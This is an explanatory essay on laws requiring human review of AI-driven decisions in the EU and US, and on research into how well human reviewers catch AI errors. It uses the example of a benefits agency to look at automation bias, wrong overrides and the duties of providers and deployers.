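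The rule covers only remote biometric identification. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI exclude searches for a number plate or a red scarf, because these don't use biometric data. They also exclude a border gate that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo, since that only verifies a claimed identity. If the gate also checks the face against a criminal database, it counts as remote identification.

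The exemption that the law may grant police, migration, border and asylum authorities is harder to defend. A wrong match in these areas can mean an arrest or a refusal at the border, yet a stadium that may lawfully scan for banned fans still needs two reviewers. Waiting for a second reviewer may let a wanted man walking through a station escape, which supports an exemption for urgent stops but doesn't explain why asylum offices would need one.

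A weaker rule in Article 26(10) still applies to police who search recorded footage. They may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the system's output.

### Clinicians and insurance denials

US health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. Roughly a dozen states now require a qualified human to be responsible for any denial on grounds of medical necessity, according to Taction Software (2026), which sells software to healthcare organisations. Washington's Senate Bill 5395 goes further than most by requiring the reviewing clinician to evaluate the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

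California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent professional to decide that care isn't medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground.

National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight Of Artificial Intelligence In Health Insurance Decisions* (2026) and Fox News' *A new law in this state bans automated insurance claim denials* describe several others. They differ mainly in how much independence they demand from the reviewer:

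| State | Start | Output that needs a human | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | June 2026 | Denials for lack of medical necessity | A clinician evaluates the individual patient's case |
| Iowa | July 2026 | Denials and downgrades | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides, and AI may not be the sole basis |
| Arizona | July 2026 | Denials | A physician reviews the case individually and uses independent medical judgment |
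| Georgia | January 2027 | Adverse determinations | A clinical peer takes part, and AI may not supersede that peer's judgment |
| Utah | January 2027 | Adverse determinations | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on a recommendation |
| Oklahoma | Bill in early 2026 | Every determination | A qualified professional reviews it, with no duty to judge independently |

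Oklahoma's bill covers the most outputs and requires the least of the reviewer. A professional who accepted every recommendation without reading it might well comply with the bill.

The enacted laws mostly require human review of denials but not of approvals. EIN Presswire's *Polis Signs Bill to Strengthen AI Guardrails in Healthcare* reports that in Colorado, AI may speed up approvals, but a qualified human must make the final decision if it recommends a denial. This lets clinicians spend longer on each case they review, since an insurer that approves 90% of requests needs them to review only a tenth. It also makes denying a request more expensive than approving it, which weakens the insurer's financial incentive to deny. The drawback is that wrong approvals go unchecked and eventually raise premiums. The same design would suit the benefits agency less well, because a claimant who receives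 money by mistake may have to pay it back a year later.

A one-sided rule also leaves a gap when nobody acts. If no clinician reviews a request, the insurer hasn't denied it, but the patient still isn't getting the treatment. Iowa partly closes this gap by also barring insurers from using AI as the only basis for delaying a request.

### Reviewers in name only

If a rule covers only decisions made "solely" by a machine, companies can easily avoid it by adding a person to the process. Suppose a bank refuses loans automatically and relies on the contract exception in Article 22. An applicant can then demand human intervention, contest the refusal and obtain meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the bank hires someone to approve the refusals without examining them, and regulators accept this as human involvement, Article 22 no longer applies. The applicant loses those rights and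 is worse off than if there were no reviewer.

Requiring a qualified professional to review decisions doesn't guarantee careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the reporting, but if the figures are right, a law that required only a doctor's signature would not have made these reviews more careful.

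Legislators can write laws that avoid this problem. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) explains in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that the EU's Platform Work Directive covers decisions that automated systems take or support. Adding a person therefore doesn't end its protection. The UK's test of meaningful involvement and the American duties of independent judgment keep a narrower scope but set a higher standard for the reviewer, and someone still has to check whether the reviewer meets it.

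The AI Act has a similar weak spot in Article 6(3). This article lets a provider treat a system on the Annex III list as not high-risk if the system does one of four limited things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
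- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

If a system qualifies, its provider is exempt from the high-risk requirements and its customers are exempt from the deployer duties. The provider only has to document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. Providers and customers therefore have an incentive to argue that any system is "preparatory" as long as a person makes the final decision.

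The European Commission rejects this argument in its draft guidelines, because human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose. It can serve only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A tool that shows a case handler the relevant benefit rules may count as preparatory, but one that recommends what to do with a particular claim does not, because the recommendation plays a decisive role. The Court reasoned similarly in SCHUFA when it refused to treat an influential score as a mere preparatory act.

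The draft also limits the exemption in other ways. A system that sorts documents into fixed folders may qualify, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" probably doesn't. A provider can't qualify by splitting a high-risk system into harmless-looking modules or cooperating AI agents, because the Commission assesses the combination. "Proper" human review must be meaningful and comprehensive, and the reviewer must consider what the original assessor considered along with the AI's result. No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling includes evaluating someone's economic situation or reliability from their personal data, so this rule would exclude most systems that score benefit claimants or borrowers.

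Summaries are a harder case. A language model might condense a claimant's 60-page file to one page without recommending anything. It doesn't openly evaluate the claim, but if it omits the doctor's letter, the handler may refuse a valid claim. The European Commission allows a document tool in migration cases to use the exemption only if, among other conditions, it doesn't filter out or hide documents. By that logic, a summary tool should often fail to qualify, because summaries leave things out.

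Providers make the first assessment themselves. Market surveillance authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules, but they first have to notice the misclassification. The guidelines are non-binding, and EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), a newsletter, reports that the final version is scheduled for the end of 2026.

### What is the human for?

Even a conscientious reviewer may achieve little if legislators haven't decided what the review is for. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that regulators often insert people into automated decisions carelessly, in ways that set up both the person and the system to fail. They call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator falls into it by adding a person to catch unusual cases, because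 people are good at those, without considering how people and machines affect each other when they work together. A claims handler who is good at unusual cases may stop noticing them after reviewing 80 claims a day that the system has already marked "refuse".

The three professors disagree sharply about how useful AI is, and they take no side on whether people or algorithms should decide. Their shared criticism is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on a view for or against automation. They list nine roles a human might play, including correcting errors, keeping the system resilient, protecting dignity, providing accountability and adding friction. They want legislators to choose openly among these roles and then regulate the technology, people and organisation together, as the law already does for railways and nuclear reactors. They use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a bad example,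 but their criticism doesn't necessarily apply to the final text.

Article 14(5) does fairly well by this standard. Its purpose is evidently to catch wrong matches, and a second, separate reviewer is a sensible way to do that. Article 22 does worse. Its recitals mention errors and discrimination, but preventing these can't be its only purpose, because it would also forbid an accurate and fair automated decision that fell under none of the exceptions.

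The politicians behind the insurance laws give several reasons for requiring a human decision, and some have little to do with catching errors. Julie Willoughby, who sponsored Arizona's law, said that a denial should come from someone "with the training and ethical duty to put patients first", according to Fox News. This is an argument about accountability, because a physician, unlike an algorithm, can lose a licence or have to explain a denial in court.

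Legislators could instead hold the insurer responsible for whatever its software does, with no physician involved. A named reviewer may even weaken accountability by taking the blame for a badly designed system. If the reviewer has five minutes and no realistic chance to disagree, their signature serves only to assign blame. After the Uber crash, the safety driver faced all of the criminal liability, although investigators had found serious failings at the company. Chiodo and colleagues therefore oppose making individual reviewers solely liable unless they acted maliciously or with serious negligence.

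Legislators most often justify a human veto by saying that a person can consider individual circumstances. Josh Becker, who sponsored California's law, said that an algorithm cannot fully understand a patient's unique medical history. Language models have weakened that claim, since they can read an entire medical record more thoroughly than a hurried clinician. But general criteria sometimes give a bad result for an unusual patient, and someone has to be allowed to make an exception. A legislature can reasonably want an accountable person to make that decision, but the law must then let the reviewer depart from the insurer's criteria.

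In Colorado, Senator Lisa Cutter called it "inhumane" to let machine intelligence make decisions that can dramatically affect a person's life, EIN Presswire reports. Neither better software nor a reviewer whom the patient never meets really answers this objection. Someone who wants a hearing gets more from the chance to state their case to a person than from a silent approval inside an insurance company. Article 22 guarantees that chance at least in contract and consent cases. Some claimants, though, might prefer software to a stranger reading about their illness.

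These purposes lead to different rules. Reviewers may catch more errors if they judge the case before seeing the AI's answer. Accountability requires a named person with real power to reject the AI's decision, and dignity requires contact with the person affected. The purposes can also conflict. If reviewers make more mistakes than the system, a legislature that cares only about accuracy should drop the review. One that cares about accountability could still keep it, but it would be accepting more wrong decisions, and claimants and patients would bear most of the harm.

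## How often human reviewers catch AI errors

Reviewers can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a correct one. Legislators who require review seem to worry mostly about the first failure, but the second can do more damage when the AI is usually right.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem. Signal detection theory describes how well people pick out something rare or faint, such as an aircraft on a noisy radar screen. Here the reviewer is looking for wrong outputs among correct ones, and three rates determine whether the review helps:

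- The AI error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong.
- The detection rate, *h*, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- The wrong override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with an incorrect decision.

Without review, the share of wrong decisions is *e*. With review it is *e*(1 − *h*) + *f*(1 − *e*), which adds the AI errors that reviewers miss to the correct outputs that they spoil. If both kinds of error cost the same, review therefore does good only if:

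*h* · *e* > *f* · (1 − *e*)

### Ten thousand benefit claims

Suppose case handlers at the benefits agency review 10,000 AI decisions. The AI gets 2% wrong, and the handlers catch 60% of those errors but override 3% of the correct decisions. These rates are invented, and none looks alarming.

| | AI was right (9,800 claims) | AI was wrong (200 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Handler accepts | 9,506 correct decisions | 80 errors remain |
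| Handler overrides | 294 new errors | 120 errors corrected |

Total errors rise from 200 to 374, so the agency would make fewer mistakes without the reviewers. The AI makes 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so wrongly overriding even a small share of the correct ones adds many errors. With a detection rate of 60%, the reviewers would reduce total errors only if they wrongly overrode less than about 1.2% of correct decisions. If the AI got only 0.5% of claims wrong, that limit would drop to 0.3%. If it got 10% wrong, the same reviewers would cut errors from 1,000 to 670.

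Review lowers the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, 120 of the 414 overrides (29%) are right.

The handlers still reduce harm if an AI error does more than 2.45 times as much harm as a wrong override (294 divided by 120). Whether that is plausible depends on what they review. If they see only refusals, an AI error is a wrong refusal, which can leave a family without rent money, and a wrong override is a payment to someone who didn't qualify. Many people would accept two or three such payments to prevent one wrong refusal. If the handlers review approvals too, both kinds of mistake include wrong refusals and wrong payments, and there is no obvious reason why the AI's mistakes would do more harm.

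Signal detection theory also distinguishes between how well reviewers can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how suspicious they must be before they override. The handlers in the example aren't bad at telling them apart, but they override too readily, so asking them to be more critical of the AI would make things worse. In the textbook version of the theory, which assumes bell-shaped distributions, they would leave the fewest errors by overriding only when they were much surer. They would then catch about 45 of the 200 errors and wrongly override about 19 correct decisions, leaving 174 errors in total, a modest improvement on the 200 without review.

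### Reviewers who trust the AI too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. Psychologists first studied it in aviation. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review of research on it in medicine, notes that most studies found better overall performance with computer advice, but that researchers often overlooked the new errors the advice introduced.

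The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, so they missed about four in five of the AI's errors. The system was simulated, and a real product that got 30% of its ratings wrong might soon lose its users' trust.

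In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023), 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans. Each read every scan twice, once with AI help and once without, in random order and two weeks apart. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. But 45.5% of the errors made with AI help were on scans that the clinician read correctly alone but misread after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. In interviews afterwards, clinicians denied that the AI had misled them.

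People often cite the 45.5% as a sign that human review doesn't work. It is a share of a small number, though: 132 of 290 errors in 8,000 readings. The AI's advice also corrected 833 readings. The published breakdown makes it possible to work out what the clinicians did when the AI was right and when it was wrong:

| | Clinicians correct without AI help | Clinicians correct with AI help |
|---|---|---|
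| AI was wrong (9.1% of readings) | 77% | 67% |
| AI was right (90.9% of readings) | 88% | 99% |

The study set out to examine automation bias, and seeing a wrong diagnosis did make the clinicians worse at spotting the error. But they still caught two thirds of the AI's errors and changed fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. Their review cut errors from 9.1%, the rate if the AI had decided alone, to 3.6%, which easily passes the test above.

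It's hard to say why these clinicians resisted wrong advice much better than the radiologists in the mammogram study. Wang and colleagues had told them how accurate the AI was, shown them examples of its mistakes and displayed its confidence in each diagnosis. The tasks also differed, and a torn ligament may be easier to judge than a mammogram.

A more recent experiment is less encouraging. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at the cases that most need a person, those where the AI has little confidence in its own answer. The AI got 76 of the 122 questions wrong, and seeing its answers led participants to adopt wrong ones more often than not. Showing them the AI's two best answers instead of one helped when the AI's answer was right but made no meaningful difference when it was wrong. An agency that sends only doubtful claims to its handlers, with the AI's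 recommendation attached, could run into the same problem.

*Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that language models could make automation bias worse, because fluent, assured writing can convey more confidence than the answer deserves. None of the studies the review identified tested this directly. The concern matters for the benefits agency because its handlers may soon read well-written reasons for refusing a claim instead of a score.

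### Reviewers who trust it too little

Human reviewers can also make an accurate AI's decisions worse, and this problem has become more important as AI has improved. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* summarises the research, drawing on a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Rieger and colleagues on highly reliable decision aids. The main finding is that when an AI is more accurate than people, a person working with it often does worse than the AI alone, though better than the person would unaided. Researchers have found this in medical diagnosis, baggage screening, the detection of fake reviews and face matching. The face-matching finding casts doubt on Article 14(5) of the AI Act, which has two people confirm each match on the assumption that they improve on the system.

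In-Mind suggests several reasons. People underestimate how accurate the AI is, even after seeing the statistics, and they take advice more readily when they think it comes from a human. They also want to contribute something, especially if they are legally responsible for the decision. A duty to review could well strengthen this wish to contribute, since a handler who accepts every output may feel useless or fear looking useless.

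Better aids don't seem to solve this problem. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested, in an experiment with 127 people, whether people use a diagnostic aid less efficiently when the aid is more reliable or the task is harder. People used the aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. They may still have performed better, but they fell further short of what was possible.

Trusting the AI too much lowers the detection rate, and trusting it too little raises the wrong override rate. The same person can do both, because it is hard to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out that a reviewer complements an AI only by following its correct recommendations and overriding its wrong ones, and that studies often find people unable to do this. At the extreme, a reviewer who overrides at random is as likely to override a correct output as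 a wrong one, so *h* equals *f*. The inequality then implies that review helps only if the AI is wrong more than half the time.

### Radiologists at work

Laboratory studies may underestimate how well reviewers perform, because mistakes harm no patients, or overestimate it, because participants know they are being watched. Field evidence is scarcer. The best of it comes from Northwell Health, a US hospital system that used an AI tool to flag possible pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the lungs).

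In a study in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of 32,501 scans over 18 months, according to RT, a respiratory care magazine. Specialist chest radiologists examined the disagreements and found that the original radiologist was right in 88.7% of them. DOTmed reported that the radiologist was right in 85.6% of cases that only the AI had flagged and in 89.8% of those where only the radiologist had found a clot.

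With about 708 disagreements, these percentages mean that the radiologists corrected roughly 628 AI errors and introduced about 80 of their own. The AI's known error rate was therefore about 1.9%, almost the same as in the benefits example. The radiologists' review worked because their wrong override rate was only about 0.25%, a twelfth of the invented 3%. They found 483 clots that the AI had missed, 15% of all confirmed cases.

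The study can't establish the detection rate, because the specialists examined only the disagreements. A clot that both the AI and the radiologist missed would count as a correct negative. The verdicts also depend on who reviews the disagreements. AuntMinnie's *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight* reported an earlier analysis of the same scans, in which the radiologists were right in only 77% of the 708 disagreements, though that is still well above half.

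*External validation of a commercial AI system for pulmonary embolism detection*, a smaller study at three hospitals, could also count errors shared by the AI and radiologists, because it compared every result with a reference diagnosis. The AI alone made 43 errors, radiologists alone made 29, and radiologists using the AI made 7. The AI mostly raised false alarms, for instance by mistaking lymph nodes for clots, while the radiologists mostly missed clots. This mix of errors is close to ideal for combining the two, because a radiologist can dismiss a false alarm on inspection, and the AI can flag a clot that the radiologist would have overlooked.

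These radiologists read the whole scan themselves, as they would have done without the AI, and signed their own diagnosis. That differs from the kind of review many laws require. A case handler who sees a recommendation and an "approve" button is in a much weaker position to catch errors.

### What public agencies know about their reviewers

Public agencies have published far less. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe or recommend human oversight and found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that it works. When they did, they usually expressed doubts. Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight described in these policies.

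The hospital studies suggest that conclusion is too broad for experts who can examine the evidence themselves. It may still hold for the officials Green had in mind. A radiologist can look at the lymph node, but a judge given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has nothing comparable to examine and may not learn for years whether the prediction was right.

One of the few known override rates comes from Poland, where labour offices introduced a scoring system in 2014 that sorted unemployed people into three groups. A person's group determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. The foundation's explanations included lack of time and fear of repercussions from supervisors.

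### Why a low override rate proves little

An override rate below 1% suggests rubber-stamping, and that is probably what happened in Poland, given the reasons, but the rate alone doesn't establish it. The override rate is *h* · *e* + *f* · (1 − *e*), so it depends on how good the AI is as well as on how careful the reviewers are.

Imagine two offices that each review 10,000 claims and override the AI on 100 of them, so both report an override rate of 1%. In the first, the AI makes 100 errors, and the reviewers correct 90 of these but wrongly overturn 10 correct decisions. Errors fall from 100 to 20. In the second, the AI makes 1,000 errors, and the reviewers correct 50 but wrongly overturn 50 correct decisions, so the total stays at 1,000.

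In practice, rates of disagreement between radiologists and AI vary widely with the tool. Northwell's radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 2% of scans. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, 52.3% of the AI's outputs fully contradicted the radiologists' reports and another 31.7% partly did. An adjudicating radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of the disputed examinations. The difference in rates is due much more to the two products than to the diligence of the radiologists.

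ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI* suggests that an override rate consistently below 5% may indicate rubber-stamping where some disagreement is expected, though it warns that the AI may simply be accurate. Any fixed threshold seems risky. A 5% threshold would raise suspicion about Northwell's radiologists, even though nearly nine-tenths of their overrides were correct. It would also flag the handlers in the benefits example, who override 4.1% of claims, for overriding too little when they actually override too much. If managers set a minimum rate, reviewers can meet it by overriding decisions that were fine.

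A falling rejection rate is also ambiguous. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at a US health system before and after it introduced another tool for finding lung clots. In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall could mean either that radiologists learned from experience that the AI was usually right or that they stopped checking.

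Some of their other findings count against simple rubber-stamping. Patient mortality stayed roughly the same even though each radiologist was reading nearly twice as many of these scans a month. Some radiologists continued to reject half of the AI's alerts while others accepted nearly all of them. They can't all have been using the tool well, unless their patients differed a great deal.

The study also recorded how often radiologists inspected an alert by moving the cursor over it. Those who inspected about 26% of alerts agreed with the AI's positive findings 91% of the time. Agreement was 81% among those who inspected only 8% of alerts, and also among those who inspected 45%. These last two groups overrode the AI equally often, although the first seems to have largely ignored the tool and the second to have examined its findings closely.

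To tell careful review from rubber-stamping, someone has to find out which outputs were wrong, including some that the reviewers accepted. A hospital can sometimes do this with later scans, although even those can be misleading. Some patients in the study had another scan within 30 days of radiologists diagnosing a clot that the AI hadn't found. In 54% of these new scans, neither the radiologists nor the AI found a clot, either because the first diagnosis was wrong or because the treatment had worked.

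### Loss of skill

Reviewers can also get worse over time at the task they are supposed to check. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot polyps. They compared procedures that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier procedures but only 22.4% of the later ones.

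This is a large drop, about a fifth of the original rate, and it happened within months among experienced doctors. But the study was observational, so the rate may have dropped because patients in the second period had fewer adenomas or because the doctors were busier. The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, not how well they review its findings, so it is only indirect evidence that reviewers lose skill.

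If the effect is real, it weakens two safeguards. Reviewers who no longer practise the task will probably catch fewer errors, and the organisation will have trouble carrying on when it switches the system off. Gaube and colleagues treat having people take over when the AI fails or reaches its limits as the least demanding form of effective oversight. If a supervisor at the benefits agency stops the system, case handlers must still be able to decide 4,000 claims a day by themselves. After five years of approving the system's decisions, many of them may never have assessed a claim from scratch.

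The obvious remedy is for handlers to practise regularly without the AI. The agency could have them decide a small random sample of claims before the system does. It could also use this sample to measure how often the AI and an unaided handler disagree, which it can't learn from ordinary review.

### Do explanations, training, time or second reviewers help?

Explanations of AI advice have helped reviewers catch errors less than people hoped. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment in 2022 and 2023 in which Jabbour and colleagues showed 572 clinicians in 13 US states nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians received advice from a deliberately biased AI, with or without images highlighting what the AI had relied on. Miliard reported in *JAMA research* that these explanations did not meaningfully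 offset the effect of the biased advice.

That may be because a highlighted region shows which part of the input the AI relied on, but not whether its answer was right. An explanation should be more useful when the reviewer can check it. For example, "Refused because the tax record shows €2,900 for March" helps a case handler more than "Refused because income exceeds the limit", because the handler can check the figure against the March payslip.

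*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of both training and confidence scores as inconsistent. Expertise in the task clearly helped in the mammogram experiment, but when the AI was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong in more than half of cases. Teaching people about automation bias could also backfire by making them distrust correct outputs. Training would have to show reviewers what happened after their own overrides, so that each learns whether to override more or less often. Hospitals can do this fairly easily with follow-up scans, but it is difficult in a court.

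Reviewers who have only seconds need more time, but none of the experiments above isolated the effect of extra time. The clinicians in the knee study averaged 14.0 seconds on a scan without AI help and 9.4 seconds with it, so seeing the AI's answer seems to shorten the review. Extra minutes at the benefits agency would help only if handlers used them to open the claimant's documents.

Second reviewers look more promising if they check only the overrides. Suppose the benefits agency sends the 414 overridden claims from the example to a second handler, who chooses the correct answer 80% of the time. The second handler confirms 96 of the 120 good overrides and 59 of the 294 bad ones. This leaves 163 errors in total, compared with the AI's original 200, and the second handler has read only 4% of the claims. However, this handler never sees the 80 AI errors that the first one accepted. The benefit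 also shrinks if the second handler tends to defer to the first.

Another approach is to withhold the AI's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, clinicians did worse with the AI than without it when the AI's estimated probability of a tear was between about 5% and 53%. Wang and colleagues calculated that hiding these outputs would reduce automation bias by 41.7%. The figure comes from combining answers from the two rounds, so they did not test it on clinicians who knew that some of the AI's answers were hidden. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) studied a related method, in which a second model identifies predictions likely to be poor so that they can be hidden from the clinician. One of their concerns was patient groups for whom the first model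 is less accurate.

Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the AI's. The knee study gives some support for this. Clinicians correctly diagnosed 77% of the cases the AI got wrong when they hadn't seen its answer, and 67% when they had. But a reviewer's first judgment should not automatically override the AI's, and a disagreement is more useful as a reason to re-examine the case. If the clinicians' unaided diagnoses had replaced the AI's, the error rate would have risen from 9.1% to 12.8%.

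### Where review adds most

Human review reduces errors most where errors are concentrated. Suppose the benefits system can pick out 1,000 doubtful claims that contain 120 of its 200 errors. If handlers review only these, with the same detection and wrong override rates as before, they correct 72 errors and wrongly change 26 correct decisions. That leaves 154 errors in total, compared with 374 when handlers review every claim. They would also have about 50 minutes for each claim instead of five.

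This depends on the system roughly identifying the claims it is likely to get wrong, and on handlers coping with harder cases. If their wrong override rate on the doubtful claims were 10% instead of 3%, they would spoil 88 correct decisions while correcting 72 wrong ones. Nobody would review the other 9,000 claims, so the 80 errors among them would go through, including any that the system made with high confidence. Reviewing a random sample of those claims would at least give an estimate of how many errors there are.

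Reviewers also need either information the AI doesn't have or, like the radiologists, a different way of judging the same evidence. Case handlers may be no better than the system at comparing an income with a limit, but they can phone a claimant and learn that the employer reported the wrong month's wages. If handlers have only the data the system has already used, and know less about how to interpret it, review is likely to add more errors than it removes.

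## Design and staffing obligations

Under organisational requirements, the provider must build a system that people can oversee, and the deployer must find those people and equip them. Legislators are trying to give overseers working conditions more like those of the hospital radiologists, who could examine the whole scan, than those of the Polish clerks, who were short of time.

The EU could have chosen a stricter model than the AI Act. According to Griesel and Matschak's *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (2025), the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI listed human approval before an output takes effect as one option, alongside later review, live monitoring with a power to intervene, and limits built into the design. In 2021 the Commission went further for policing, migration and asylum, where it wanted a human to make every final decision. The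 AI Act did not adopt either prior human approval or human final decisions as a general rule.

### What the provider has to build

Article 14 places a general duty on providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

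Under the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider must then enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, gives suggestions for each. It isn't binding, but one of its two running examples, an automatic system for granting aid to families, is close to the benefits agency's system.

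Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A general accuracy figure isn't enough for this, because a case handler who knows that the system gets 98% of claims right still doesn't know which ones to check. It would help more to know that the system often misreads the work history of people with several short contracts.

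Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is an odd requirement for a software company, since awareness is a state of mind and may not help much. The clinicians in the knee study denied that the AI had misled them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* questions why the article singles out this bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can do similar damage.

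AESIA suggests a more concrete measure, a "forced error" mode that tests whether staff trust the system too much. If the benefits agency planted 100 wrong decisions among real ones and handlers caught 60, it could estimate their detection rate at 60%, which it cannot do from ordinary review. The system would have to withdraw the other 40 before any letters went out. The planted errors would also need to resemble real ones, because handlers who easily spot a refusal addressed to the wrong person might still miss a misread payslip. The agency would also have to count correct decisions that handlers wrongly overrode, because otherwise they could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

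Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "eligibility 0.62", the handler needs to know whether this is a probability, and of what. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the result. An example is "This claim would have succeeded if March income had been €180 lower", which a handler can compare with a payslip.

Handlers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Roughly, a handler disregards a recommendation by deciding the claim independently, overrides a decision by replacing it, and reverses one by undoing it after it has taken effect. Reversal is the hardest to build. To reverse a refusal made three weeks ago, the software has to restore the claimant's entitlement from the original date, release the arrears and correct any other records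 that relied on the refusal.

The law requires overseers to be able to override the system, not to approve each output. The provider therefore doesn't breach this duty merely because the system pays 3,000 claims in a day that no handler has opened, as long as the overseers could have stepped in. The separate, general duty to make oversight effective covers whether they had any practical chance of noticing an error.

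Finally, overseers must be able to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, using a button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Stopping is not always safe. A smart insulin pump, AESIA's other example, could harm the patient if it simply switched off. At the benefits agency, suppose a supervisor presses the button at 11 o'clock, when the system has decided 1,500 of the day's 4,000 claims. Some of those decisions may have a payment order but no letter, or a letter but no payment order. To halt in a safe state, the system would finish or cancel each of these, keep paying people whose claims it had already granted, and pass the other 2,500 claims to case handlers. The provider has to work this out in advance, since nobody can do it when the button is pressed.

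The Act's recitals add two measures that don't depend on a vigilant person. The first is to build in operational constraints that the system cannot override (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu). For example, the benefits system could be unable to refuse a claim when it failed to read one of the documents. The second, in *Recital 73*, is to include mechanisms that guide overseers on whether, when and how to intervene. An alert that reads "refusals of part-time workers are up by a third since Monday" gives a supervisor much more information than a stop button alone.

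### What the deployer has to do

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An overseer can have three of these and still fail for lack of the fourth. At the agency they might mean:

- Competence: the handler knows benefit law well enough to recognise a wrong refusal.
- Training: the handler knows how this particular system tends to fail and how to correct it on the screen.
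- Authority: the handler can change the result without asking a manager, and without suffering for it at the next appraisal.
- Support: the handler has enough time, access to the claimant's documents and someone to ask about hard cases.

The Act doesn't specify how many overseers a million claims need, how long their training should last or how many claims each may handle in a day. The deployer also remains free to organise its own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. An agency could therefore appoint one well-trained supervisor for the whole system and argue that it had complied. The best counterargument would be that one person watching 4,000 decisions a day lacks "the necessary support", but a court would have to accept it.

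Deployers must also monitor the system's operation. If a deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, the European Commission's text of Article 26 requires it to suspend use and inform the provider or distributor, as well as the market surveillance authority, without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions count as meeting the monitoring duty if they comply with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

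The duty to suspend is potentially the strongest in the article, because the deployer needs only a reason for concern, not proof. Managers will also be more reluctant to carry it out than any other duty in the article. If an unaided decision takes 30 minutes, the agency's 50 case handlers could decide 700 claims in a seven-hour day, and the backlog would grow by 3,300 claims every working day. After two weeks, 33,000 people would be waiting for money. A manager who suspects that the system wrongly refuses a few dozen people a day might well conclude that stopping it would hurt more people than letting it run.

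An agency can reduce this problem by preparing for a suspension. It could arrange to borrow staff from other offices or to make provisional payments to claimants in the queue. It might also want to suspend only part of the system, such as refusals of part-time workers. The article refers to suspending "the use of that system", so it is unclear whether a partial suspension would be enough.

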